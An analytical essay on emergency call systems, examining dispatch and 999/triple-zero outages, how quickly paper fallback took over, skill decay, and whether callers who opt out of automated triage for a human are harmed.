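Call-takers on a human line also depend on software to see the queue, find the address and send the ambulance. When it stops, they have to do all of that by hand. Under the White House's Blueprint, human fallback should be available immediately in such systems. In the failures that official inquiries have examined, fallback took from a quarter of an hour to more than a day.

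### London, 1992 and 2017

London's ambulance service moved to a new computer-aided dispatch system in one step on the morning of 26 October 1992, and its controllers gave up the paper records they had used as a check. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) explains that the software needed near-perfect information about every ambulance's location and status. As the day got busier, it lost track of vehicles, sent several to one incident or overlooked the nearest one, and produced error messages faster than staff could clear them. The messages slowed the software further, and the phone lines clogged with people ringing back to ask where their ambulance was. The average ringing time peaked at about ten minutes, although crews carried fewer patients than on a normal October day.

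The inquiry team concluded that the computer had not failed "in a technical sense". The trouble probably lasted longer because no crash forced anyone to abandon the system. Staff returned to a partly manual method on the afternoon of the 27th, more than a day after the launch.

The system crashed on 4 November, soon after 2 am. A programmer had left in some code that used up a little of the server's memory whenever the system sent a vehicle, and after three weeks the memory ran out. A standby server should have taken over, but nobody had tested it with the printers that staff were using by then. Staff listened to the call tapes to make sure they had every call, then switched to paper. Few people were calling at that hour, so the crash did less damage than the slow failure the week before. No coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

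London Ambulance Service's dispatch system crashed on New Year's Day 2017, the service's busiest night of the year. Digital Health's *London Ambulance NY outage linked to high demand* (2017) puts the crash at 12:14 am. According to the service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), an old upgrade had stopped the database from emptying its recycle bin properly, and under heavy use the clean-up took all the computing power. Flood's *London Ambulance Service* (2017) reports that staff worked with pen and paper from 12:30 to 5:15 am.

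London ambulance staff switched to paper quickly but could not keep up with the calls. They had the same triage questions on a card index, which is much slower to use, and the service gets more than 2,500 calls between midnight and 6 am on New Year's Day, compared with 700 to 800 normally. Neighbouring ambulance services were also busy and could take few calls. Other agencies, some in Scotland, answered 494. One call rang for nearly 25 minutes, and some people waited up to seven hours for an ambulance, according to BBC's *IT fault led to new year London ambulance delays, report finds*.

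Engineers had the software running again within 90 minutes. Getting back to normal took four more hours, because staff had to enter the paper records while new calls kept coming in.

One patient died after a possible delay. The patient was conscious and breathing when the call came, but no ambulance was free. The call handler stayed on the line and raised the priority when the patient got worse. A crew arrived 12 minutes later, too late to save the patient. The service left the coroner to judge what effect any delay had. Some high-priority patients wait every New Year's night, so this patient might have died even if the computer had been working.

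Four months later the service deliberately switched to paper overnight to install an update. The update failed its tests, and staff stayed on paper until 13:30. The same method had collapsed at New Year, but this time, under ordinary demand, there were no measurable delays.

### The 999 failure of June 2023

BT's operators answer every 999 call in the United Kingdom and connect callers to the police, fire, ambulance or coastguard service. At 06:24 on 25 June 2023, a faulty configuration file began to cut callers off. BT could not find the cause and after about an hour tried to switch to its backup platform. The attempt failed and turned a partial outage into a total one. Nobody could get through for an hour and 19 minutes, according to the UK government's *Public Emergency Call Service disruption, Sunday 25 June 2023* (2024).

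When BT's 999 call handling failed, the backup came on at 08:50, almost two and a half hours after the first fault. In *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024), the communications regulator Ofcom blamed poorly documented instructions and a team unfamiliar with the process. The backup struggled with demand and lacked some functions, so control rooms had to ask callers where they were until service returned to normal at 16:56. The public had no consistent national advice until about 15:45, and the fire service and coastguard had no alternative number to offer.

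The government counted 9,641 callers who could not get through to 999. Ofcom later put the number at 12,392, with nearly 14,000 failed attempts. Neither reported any confirmed serious harm, but one or two extra deaths on a Sunday would be hard to notice without looking for them. BT filters out about 30% of 999 calls as repeats, misdials or nuisance. About 53% of 999 calls are for an ambulance, and in Copenhagen roughly 7 medical calls in 1,000 concerned a cardiac arrest. At those rates, Ofcom's total would have included about 30 cardiac arrests. If one in ten such patients normally survives, at most about three people would have died because their calls failed, and fewer if callers soon got through on another attempt.

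### Failures that staff cannot see

A total outage is at least easy to notice. In 2023, the emergency call services could see that their phones had gone quiet. But on 18 September 2025, the Australian phone company Optus blocked most emergency calls from several states and territories for almost 14 hours without realising it.

Engineers from Optus's contractor Nokia took a firewall out of service to upgrade it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) explains that the network rerouted ordinary calls around the gap but not emergency calls, so most customers' phones seemed to work. Alerts went off at both companies. Nokia's engineers assumed the upgrade had caused a false alarm, and Optus's engineers asked Nokia about the alerts but did not follow up. James reports in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* that 455 of 605 emergency calls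 failed.

Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total. The affected area made 605 calls in 14 hours, or about 43 an hour if spread evenly, and only about 11 an hour connected. A regional count would have shown the failures within an hour or two, except perhaps in the quietest part of the night. Telstra, which runs the service that answers emergency calls, noticed nothing unusual either. Phones are supposed to switch to a rival network when their own is unavailable, but iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that only 66 of the 605 numbers did.

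Chisholm told senators in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that Optus first notified his department of the outage at 2:45 pm. Seven minutes later, Optus added that the problem was over and had affected up to ten calls. Chisholm linked three deaths to the outage, while James counts two. Neither figure shows that a connected call would have saved anyone. Australia's communications regulator has taken Optus's mobile company to court over 1,005 alleged breaches (ACMA, 2026).

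| Failure | Time from fault to a working fallback | Calls affected | Harm established |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, October 1992 | More than a day | Ringing times up to about 10 minutes | No death that a coroner attributed to delay |
| London, New Year 2017 | About 15 minutes | 494 answered by other agencies | One death after a possible delay |
| UK 999, June 2023 | 2 hours 26 minutes | 12,392 callers failed to connect | None confirmed |
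| Optus, September 2025 | None before the repair, almost 14 hours | 455 of 605 failed | Two or three deaths linked, cause unsettled |

The review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott blamed the outage on a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineers followed the procedure they had selected, that three reviewers had approved it, and that the engineer who isolated the firewall did so as a precaution. The objection seems fair. More discipline might have prevented the fault, but once it existed, only a monitor that separated emergency calls by region was likely to expose it quickly.

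Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software had a less visible version of the same problem. It processed 169,049 of 226,130 calls (74.7%) and was down for the rest. Blomberg and colleagues kept dispatchers from knowing whether it was running unless it raised an alert, which suited a masked trial. In daily use, a dispatcher who saw no alert could not tell whether the software had found nothing alarming or had not processed the call.

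The software's downtime did little harm because the dispatchers didn't rely on it. The 57,000 unprocessed calls probably included about 375 cardiac arrests, since the downtime affected arrests and other calls equally. At its 85% sensitivity, the software would have caught about 320 of them, while it missed only about 170 in the calls it did process. If the dispatchers had relied on it, downtime would therefore have caused nearly twice as many missed arrests as the software's own mistakes. Counting every call, its sensitivity falls from 85% to about 64%, below the dispatchers' 77.5%. A light on the screen that goes out when the software stops processing calls would show dispatchers that it was down, but the software would still miss the arrests in those calls.

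### Deaths during hospital attacks

Studies of ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, cover enough patients to estimate how many die when hospital systems fail, which inquiries into single outages can't do. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, used claims from Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for older people. They looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because an attack also changes who gets admitted afterwards. About 3 in 100 such patients normally die in hospital, compared with about 4 in 100 during an attack. They estimate that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients.

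The harm also spreads to hospitals whose computers are working. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers two emergency departments in San Diego during a month-long attack on a neighbouring hospital group. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35% from the previous four weeks, the median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47. This is a before-and-after study of one event, so some of the increase may have had other causes.

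Both concern attacks that last weeks and disable laboratories, scanners and records together. A two-hour dispatch failure is much smaller, so the one-in-a-hundred figure should not be applied to it. The San Diego result does apply in one respect, because a control room that sends its calls elsewhere also lengthens the queue there.

### What keeps a paper system usable

The first condition is that the fallback doesn't fail along with the main system. In Oakland, California, dispatchers' screens froze at 8:30 pm one Wednesday, and they found that their phones and internet were down too. Fibre-optic and copper lines were damaged, and both of the police department's fallback systems were compromised, according to KTVU's *Oakland 911 disruption*. The department began sending calls to other agencies at 9:45. CBS News' *Oakland 911 system goes down, calls rerouted to Alameda County* reports that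 its dispatchers then moved to the county's and the fire department's control rooms and handled only the most urgent police calls.

Working on paper takes preparation. A control room that finds addresses by computer should keep printed maps and street indexes, since the computerised ones may fail along with the rest of the system. After 2017, London Ambulance Service gave its staff laminated cards listing the minimum details to write on each form, and had shift managers check the forms as staff filled them in. It trained ambulance crews as well as control staff, because without screens, control staff know where the ambulances are only if the crews tell them. It also clarified the job of the runners who carry paper around the room.

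Planners can easily forget that paper records have to be entered into the computer afterwards. In London the paper forms and the computer used different numbers, so staff had to match them up later. The service's reviewers recommended writing the form's number on the call log and the crew's patient record from the start. They also wanted staff to note when calls were cancelled, because otherwise a cancelled call looks like a very long wait. A sensible order would be to enter open incidents first, then return to the software, and enter finished incidents during a quiet shift.

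Staff also need a rule for when to switch. In 1992 staff worked with a failing system for more than a day, and in 2023 BT took an hour to decide. Under a simple rule, call-takers would start writing on paper as soon as the software fails to save a call, without waiting for an engineer's opinion. If the fault soon passes, this adds little work. At New Year rates of about seven calls a minute, five minutes on paper would leave around 35 forms to enter, compared with more than 600 after 90 minutes.

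Moving a whole phone network to a backup is riskier, as BT discovered, so that rule has to include a way to undo the switch. The rule also has to be short. Surfing Complexity praises Schott's advice that a small trained team able to adapt is more useful than a large document covering every scenario. In *Minister, when it comes to calling triple zero*, Australian senator Sarah Henderson's account of a hearing, Schott criticises a 40-page risk document as too convoluted to implement.

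### How fast the skill goes

When Londoners rang in 2017, the staff who answered were slow but still knew what to ask, because their cards held the same questions as the software. Where the software does the sorting itself, staff may be slower when it fails and also less able to sort by hand.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 articles on skills that people learned and then stopped using. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, so a typical person did worse than roughly 92% of people fresh from training. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern in 16 airline pilots who flew a simulator without automation. They could still handle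 the aircraft, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. Sorting emergency calls depends almost entirely on mental skills.

Skill may fade even in people who do the job every day. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, so the six-point drop is only suggestive. There seem to be no comparable measurements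 for dispatchers.

Copenhagen's dispatchers probably stayed in practice, since they worked without the software a quarter of the time and took little notice of it the rest. A service whose staff do follow the advice could hide it on a random share of calls, which would keep them in practice and provide the comparison needed to judge overrides. If the advice is good, decisions on those calls will be worse, so this is better suited to calls about patients who can safely wait than to suspected cardiac arrests.

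### Paying for something rarely used

Whether manual fallback is worth the money depends on how often systems fail. London's dispatch software had ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016. They lasted from about half an hour to nearly seven hours each, and about 33 hours in total, or 11 hours a year. London Ambulance Service noted no significant effects from eight of them. Reviewers thought the service had fewer outages than comparable organisations.

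Drills are easy to justify when the system fails more than three times a year. London has five shifts of control staff and planned at least two or three switches to paper a year, so that each shift would practise once every two years. Real failures would give each shift roughly two more practices every three years. If a planned switch lasts six hours, the service would spend about 15 hours a year on paper because of drills and 11 because of failures. The April switch suggests that drills can do patients very little harm if managers pick quiet hours. But one drill every two years is not much, given how much people forget in a year, and quiet hours don't prepare staff well for New Year's Eve. The reviewers therefore asked for planned switches before big events where possible.

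National networks fail less often. The 2023 outage was the first nationwide loss of the UK's 999 service in 86 years. Australia has had more trouble lately, with Optus outages in 2023 and 2025 and a Telstra fault on 8 July 2026 that affected more than 600 emergency calls, according to Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage*. Staff can't stay skilled at something they do once in a career, so at this level money is better spent on replacing old equipment and on simple, automatic backups that are tested often. Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Telstra fault may have come from a 20-year-old server worth about $30,000, and that the company faces fines of up to $30 million.

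Drills and forms cost much less than the staff who would use them. If the software in the earlier staffing example stopped, the three call-takers would fall behind by 60 calls every hour, even on an ordinary day, and practice with paper forms would not close that gap. An agency that automates its front line has to keep enough trained staff on call or arrange for a neighbouring agency to take the overflow, though London's neighbours could offer little help on the night it needed them.

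## Whether people who opt out are harmed

The call-takers who step in when software fails also serve people who refuse to use it while it is working. The White House promised in its Blueprint that nobody would be worse off for opting out. In an emergency, though, opting out can delay help both for the person who does it and for everyone else waiting for a call-taker.

Opting out harms a person if the human route is slower, her condition worsens during the delay, and the human decisions aren't enough better to make up for it. The break-even rule for human checks applies here too.

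Suppose a caller waits two extra minutes to reach a person while someone is in cardiac arrest. At one percentage point a minute, the wait lowers the chance of survival by two points. If missing an arrest lowers it by ten points, people's detection rate would have to be 20 percentage points higher than the software's to make up for the delay. In Copenhagen, people caught fewer arrests than the software, so on that evidence the wait would have been a mistake.

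Opting out harms others by making them wait longer. In the earlier staffing example, software answers 90 calls an hour and three people answer the other 30, with a mean wait of 28 seconds. If one in ten of the software's callers asks for a person instead, the human line receives nine more three-minute calls an hour, and its mean wait rises to about 72 seconds. Each opt-out therefore adds, on average, nearly two and a half minutes to the combined wait of the 30 callers who had no choice in the matter.

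If those 30 callers reported cardiac arrests at Copenhagen's rate of 7 in 1,000, a line that busy around the clock would result in about one more death a month. A fourth call-taker would prevent these deaths by cutting the mean wait to 14 seconds. Answering the most urgent calls first would prevent most of them, if the agency could tell which calls those were.

### The nearest evidence

No published study seems to compare outcomes for patients who refused an automated emergency route with those for similar patients who accepted it. Few services have offered the choice, and Norfolk's opt-out, which is recent, covers only a non-emergency line.

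England's NHS 111, which handles urgent problems that are not emergencies, allows a rough comparison because people can use it by phone or online. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* reports that 21% of completed online sessions in April 2024 ended in advice to get an ambulance or emergency treatment. The figure for phone calls in September 2018 was 23%, according to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*. The similarity means little because the figures are more than five years apart, probably come from different kinds of patients, and don't measure how many people got the right advice. Both routes also use decision software, so people who phone instead of going online don't opt out of it.

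Phone triage also misses some people who become seriously ill. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* covers 40,261 patients, of whom 1,200 died or needed organ support within 30 days. NHS 111 had referred 890 of them (74.2%) for an ambulance or urgent assessment and had told the other 310 to look after themselves or seek non-urgent care. The study did not test the online route on the same patients, so it can't show which route is safer.

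*Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026) compares two groups of calls that adults in Bradford made to NHS 111 between January 2022 and June 2023: 19,056 in which the caller hung up before speaking to a health advisor, and 168,609 in which the advisor completed triage. Within 72 hours, 5.8% of the first group and 18% of the second went to an emergency department with a problem that needed its facilities. The median time to arrival was 10 hours for those who had hung up and 8 hours for the others. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and time of call, people who had hung up were about a third as likely to arrive in any given hour.

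This could be harm from waiting. If the two groups were equally ill, about 2,300 people who needed a hospital did not go to one within three days. But people whose symptoms eased were probably more likely to hang up, and advisors send some people to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home. Pilbery and colleagues could not see who had used NHS 111 Online, and about a fifth of the calls that ended early could not be matched to a patient. The study is best read as a warning that when human lines are understaffed, a long wait for a person can end in no contact at all.

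Choosing a person over a chatbot isn't always slower. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people to recall a recent dealing with a company. Between 77% and 79% of chatbot users waited less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who dealt with a person. But chatbots solved only 34% to 42% of problems, while human agents solved 79% to 87%. A customer whose chatbot fails still has to queue for a person. If a chatbot takes two minutes and succeeds 38% of the time, trying it first saves time on average only when waiting for and talking to a person takes more than about five minutes.

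The same arithmetic applies to San Diego County's non-emergency line, where Hyper diverts about a fifth of calls and the other callers wait about two minutes for a dispatcher. If a dispatcher's call lasts three minutes, starting with Hyper saves the average caller time only if Hyper's part of the call takes less than about a minute. The sheriff's office has not published how long that part takes. A caller who is sure the software can't help would do better to ask for a person immediately, provided she doesn't lose her priority by doing so. If every caller did this, though, the wait would grow again.

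Comparisons from other fields are even less direct. A caller who wants a human interpreter instead of machine translation has to wait for one to join the line, but no study seems to have measured how this wait affects patients. The White House notes that airports with automated identity checks have a supervisor to help travellers the system misidentifies. Seeing the supervisor may take a few minutes, which seldom matters.

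Mail ballots are a more useful example. In many parts of the United States, software compares the signature on the envelope with the one on file. It is less reliable for voters with disabilities, those with short or hyphenated names, and those who have changed their name. By 2022 at least 24 states required a correction process, in which officials contact the voter by phone, email or post and the voter confirms the signature or supplies a new one. A corrected ballot counts if it meets the deadline, so delay harms the voter only if it runs past that point, when the vote is lost. In cardiac arrest, by contrast, there is no period when delay is harmless. The correction process also helps only voters who get the message and act on it.

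### Who opts out

Comparing people who opt out with people who don't would be misleading even if services published the figures. Callers who are frightened or badly hurt may insist on a person, which would make the human route look more dangerous than it is, but callers with minor problems and plenty of time may also prefer a person, which would make it look safer. People whom the software understands poorly have the strongest reason to opt out, and they may have worse outcomes whichever route they take.

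The Bradford callers who hung up were younger than the others (a median age of 37 against 41), called more often outside working hours, and were more likely to live in the most deprived fifth of areas (55% against 50%). A phone line staffed by people but with long waits may therefore mostly serve those who can stay on the phone.

A related choice is whether to skip a phone queue for medical help. At busy times, callers to Denmark's out-of-hours medical services could wait more than 25 minutes for an answer, according to *Do callers to out-of-hours care misuse an option to jump the phone queue?* Ebert, Huibers and colleagues (2019), in *Giving callers the option to bypass the telephone waiting line*, tested an "emergency access button" that let callers skip the queue if they thought their problem was severe. An earlier Danish study gives some reason to expect that most callers wouldn't press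 it. About 6% of callers rated their own condition as highly severe or possibly life-threatening, and doctors rated 4.5% of callers as highly severe. These similar totals don't show that callers and doctors rated the same people as severe.

The Swedish dispatch trial is a poor source on opting out of automated decisions because its patients were refusing to take part in a study. Of its 1,495 remaining comparisons, 250 (17%) included a patient who declined. Each comparison involved two or three patients, so if refusals were independent of one another, about 8% of patients refused. The ethics board had exempted the researchers from asking for consent during the emergency, so they wrote to patients afterwards, when refusing could no longer delay an ambulance. A dispatcher and nurses had also made the decision in every case. Some patients who would have refused may never have opened the letter,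 and some who did refuse may have been thinking of their medical records and not of the software.

Spangler and colleagues found that the patients excluded from their analysis resembled those who stayed. This is weaker evidence about the patients who refused than it seems, because excluding a comparison also removed the other patients in it, most of whom had presumably not refused.

A service could separate the effect of opting out from differences between the people who do and don't opt out by randomising the offer. Some callers would hear that they can ask for a person and others would not, and researchers would compare outcomes for everyone in the two groups, whatever they chose. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the share of callers who took the offer, among those who heard it, estimates the effect on the callers who took it, provided that hearing the offer does not itself affect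 outcomes. *Development and evaluation of an “emergency access button”* (Ebert, Huibers and colleagues, 2017) describes a plan for a randomised trial of such a button in Denmark, with patients' satisfaction and feeling of safety as the outcomes.

A trial of health outcomes would have to be large. Suppose 3% of callers normally suffer serious harm, 8% take the offer, and taking it doubles their risk. The overall rate would rise only from 3% to 3.24%, and a trial would need about 82,000 callers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. NHS 111 receives enough calls for both groups in about three days, but Copenhagen's control room would need more than a year.

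Randomising caller by caller would also hide the harm to other callers, since callers with and without the opt-out offer would wait in the same lengthened queue. A service could avoid this by making the offer only on randomly chosen days and comparing everyone who called on those days with everyone who called on the others.

### How long people will wait for a person

The evidence on what people want is much better. In paid online experiments, Kagan and colleagues let participants choose between queuing for a server who was certain to solve their problem and going straight to one that might fail and send them to a second queue. Participants often chose the certain server even when that took longer on average, and even when nothing revealed which server was the bot. They disliked both the uncertainty and the transfers. Knowing that the server that might fail was a bot made them even less willing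 to choose it only when the waits were long.

Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be dislike of starting again with somebody else. A separate survey by Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, found that customers preferred a transfer in which the first agent explains the problem to the next, even if it meant a longer wait. In the experiments, more people chose the bot when they saw the average total waiting time for each route, and when the wait for a person after the bot failed was shorter. An emergency service could make both changes, which would reduce opt-outs without forbidding any.

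How much people value human involvement varies a great deal with the setting. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 Australians to choose between hypothetical screening programmes. On average, they would accept AI in place of one of the two radiologists who now read each scan if results came 10 days sooner. They wanted results 21 days sooner if AI decided which scans a specialist would see, and about 39 days sooner if AI worked alone. Women now wait about two weeks for results, so faster results could not make up for either of these last two uses of AI.

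The sample was sharply divided, which these averages don't show. About 42% were strongly against AI, 40% cared mostly about its accuracy, and the remaining 18% had concerns. Pearce and colleagues estimated that introducing AI in a way that went against these preferences could cut participation by up to 22%. If so, refusing an opt-out would harm the people who stayed away because they had no human route they trusted, and queue calculations leave out this harm.

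People who need help soon seem to care more about time. *Caregiver Preferences for AI-Supported Telemedicine in Pediatric Palliative Care* (2026) reports that waiting time accounted for about 60% of the weight in caregivers' choices. Predicted uptake of an AI-supported service was 97.5% if it answered within 6 hours but 55.0% if it took 48. With a 6-hour wait, uptake was almost the same (97.4%) when doctors and nurses replaced the AI support.

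People also care about quality. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), having a clinician present made respondents 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a medical visit. AI that performed as well as a general practitioner had about the same effect (19.1 points), and AI that outperformed specialists had a larger one (32.5 points). *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* reports that surgical patients preferred a doctor with less accurate information to a more accurate chatbot, but the result is hard to trust because the text and a figure caption label the two options in opposite ways.

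None of these people were in an emergency when they answered. A caller whose husband has collapsed is probably more like the caregivers than the women imagining a scan, and would take whichever voice answered first. Preferences about who ranks patients may be firmer. According to *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, people found it more acceptable for hospital staff than for a computer program to order a waiting list, even when the two performed equally well.

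### The case for a right to a person, and against it

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. They reason that physicians help patients work out what they value and act on it, that AI systems may be biased and opaque, and that patients can reasonably worry about what AI will do to health care and society. In a presentation, Holm (2024) described this as a right to "human only" care.

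A reply, *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), accepts the right but not the argument that patients have a rational interest in refusing. If the right depended on good reasons, somebody would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. That objection is stronger in a control room, where nobody has time to ask for or assess reasons.

Autonomy justifies a great deal of risk when the person choosing is the one who bears it, which is why an adult may refuse a lifesaving blood transfusion. But the person who calls about a cardiac arrest is never the patient, so if a bystander insists on a human operator, the patient bears the risk of any delay. The autonomy argument therefore fits a conscious patient calling about her own chest pain much better than it fits the most urgent calls, though her choice may also delay help for strangers.

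The accessibility argument for human fallback is harder to answer. Stroke can slur a person's speech, and callers may be deaf, speak a language that the software handles badly, or be whispering because an attacker is in the house. The automated route may not work for them at all, in which case going to a person doesn't delay them. The White House observed that people who have trouble with an automated system may be the ones most likely to need human help. Its example was Colorado's unemployment benefits, which required applicants to verify their identity by smartphone with no human alternative readily available. Callers whom the software can't understand can't opt out by speaking, so they need a fallback that starts without their asking.

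In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) makes the fullest case against a general right of this kind, writing mainly about government decisions such as bail and welfare. He argues that a program will often make fewer mistakes than a person doing the same task. Adding human review will correct some errors and create others, so he judges it by its effect on total errors. He points to federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, and to studies in which probation officers' overrides made risk predictions less accurate.

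Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged and who was refused housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into it. Human review helped her, but Huq asks what happens when an imaginary Elizabeth Taylor, whom the program correctly refused, also appeals. Reviewers can't easily tell the two apart, and he expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. He would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a program that has sound training data and meets industry standards. He thinks regular audits would do more good than reviewing cases one at a time.

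Opting out can harm a whole city. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective program that predicted which water pipes were defective. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment, which found defective pipes far less often.

Much of the evidence from dispatch and bail supports Huq on accuracy. Swedish staff who departed from the risk score usually did worse, and most bail judges did no better than the software. His point about self-selection also fits Bradford, where callers who gave up waiting for a person were poorer than those who stayed on the line. But Huq is discussing review of decisions a program has already made. A caller who opts out at the start has no bad result to appeal, so she has less reason to game the system unless she thinks a person would be easier to persuade.

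Huq also limits his argument because he thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, and deciding whom to help first has one. In the Swedish trial, the researchers had to decide that an abnormal first assessment should count four times as much as a hospital admission or death within 30 days. Calibration cannot determine whether that weight was right. People could choose the weight in advance for all patients, without needing a person on each call.

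In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the broader argument that machines should decide because human decisions are flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This objection is fair for parole or child custody, but weaker for deciding whether to send an ambulance immediately, where callers mostly want speed and accuracy. Even then, a person may be better at calming someone who has to give chest compressions.

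The objection that opting out can delay help for strangers deserves more attention than it gets. Huq mentions in a footnote that rights often burden people who aren't exercising them. Defenders of an opt-out can answer that the agency, not the caller, decided how many people to employ. That is right when the agency is setting its budget, but it doesn't help decide who waits when three call-takers are on duty at two in the morning. Defenders can also answer that callers with trivial problems have always delayed others and nobody proposes to ban them. But control rooms sort those callers to the back, and an opt-out that skipped the sorting would give the people who use it a new privilege.

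In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2022) argue for a right to a second opinion that need not come from a physician. In dispatch, a second program could check the first in seconds without occupying a call-taker. This would protect patients only if the two programs made different mistakes, and it would not satisfy people who object to any use of AI.

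According to Shany (2023), lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. For a right to a human decision in emergencies, the analysis is the weakest justification, because no one has measured how often a human decision would have saved a life or led to a death.

### Four ways to offer a person

Services don't have to choose between an unlimited opt-out and none. Four designs put the human contact at different points.

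| Design | The caller who wants a person | Other callers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opt-out in the urgent step | Gets one once help is on its way | No added delay during that step | Fails callers whom the software can't understand |
| Human line with a guaranteed answer time | Gets one after a short, known wait | Little delay if staffing allows for opt-outs | Cost |
| Software ranks calls while people answer them | Gets one, sooner if the call sounds urgent | Urgent callers gain and the rest wait longer | Ignores objections to being scored |
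| Review after the event | Gets one later | No delay | Too late for this patient |

Removing the opt-out from the urgent step makes sense if that step is very short. Software might check whether the patient is conscious and breathing, send an ambulance if the answers are bad, and only then offer to connect the caller to a person. The caller would be without that choice for perhaps twenty seconds. Silence, confusion or an unsupported language should automatically move the call to the front of the human queue. Otherwise, the design would be most dangerous for the callers who most need a person. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR would also make it hard to run this step without a person involved.

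A guaranteed answer time gives callers the most control, but only if the service has enough staff to meet it. In the example, the nine opt-outs an hour mean the service would need five call-takers instead of four to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds. The service also has to decide what happens when it misses the target. The software could then start asking its questions while the caller keeps her place in the queue, so she doesn't keep waiting in silence.

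In the third design, people answer the calls and software decides their order. This would reduce the harm to other callers, because someone with a minor problem who wanted to speak to a person would not delay someone having a stroke. The Swedish trial suggests that this is practical, but the software can't rank callers on hold until they have given some information. A single question at the start, or something like the Danish button, could provide enough for a rough order. A caller who refuses even that could keep her place by time of arrival, so she would bear most of the consequences of refusing.

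Review after the event suits decisions that can still be reversed. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions alongside system-wide regulation. Ballot correction is a similar process already in use. If software tells a patient with a slow infection to stay at home, a review the next morning may still be in time.

For emergency lines, the third design, which starts with a very short automated step, looks safest because it delays other callers least and still puts a person on the call. A non-emergency line can use the second, since two minutes on hold rarely harms anyone there. With either design, the agency would have to track hospital outcomes for some of the callers who asked for a person before it could tell them whether asking had harmed them.
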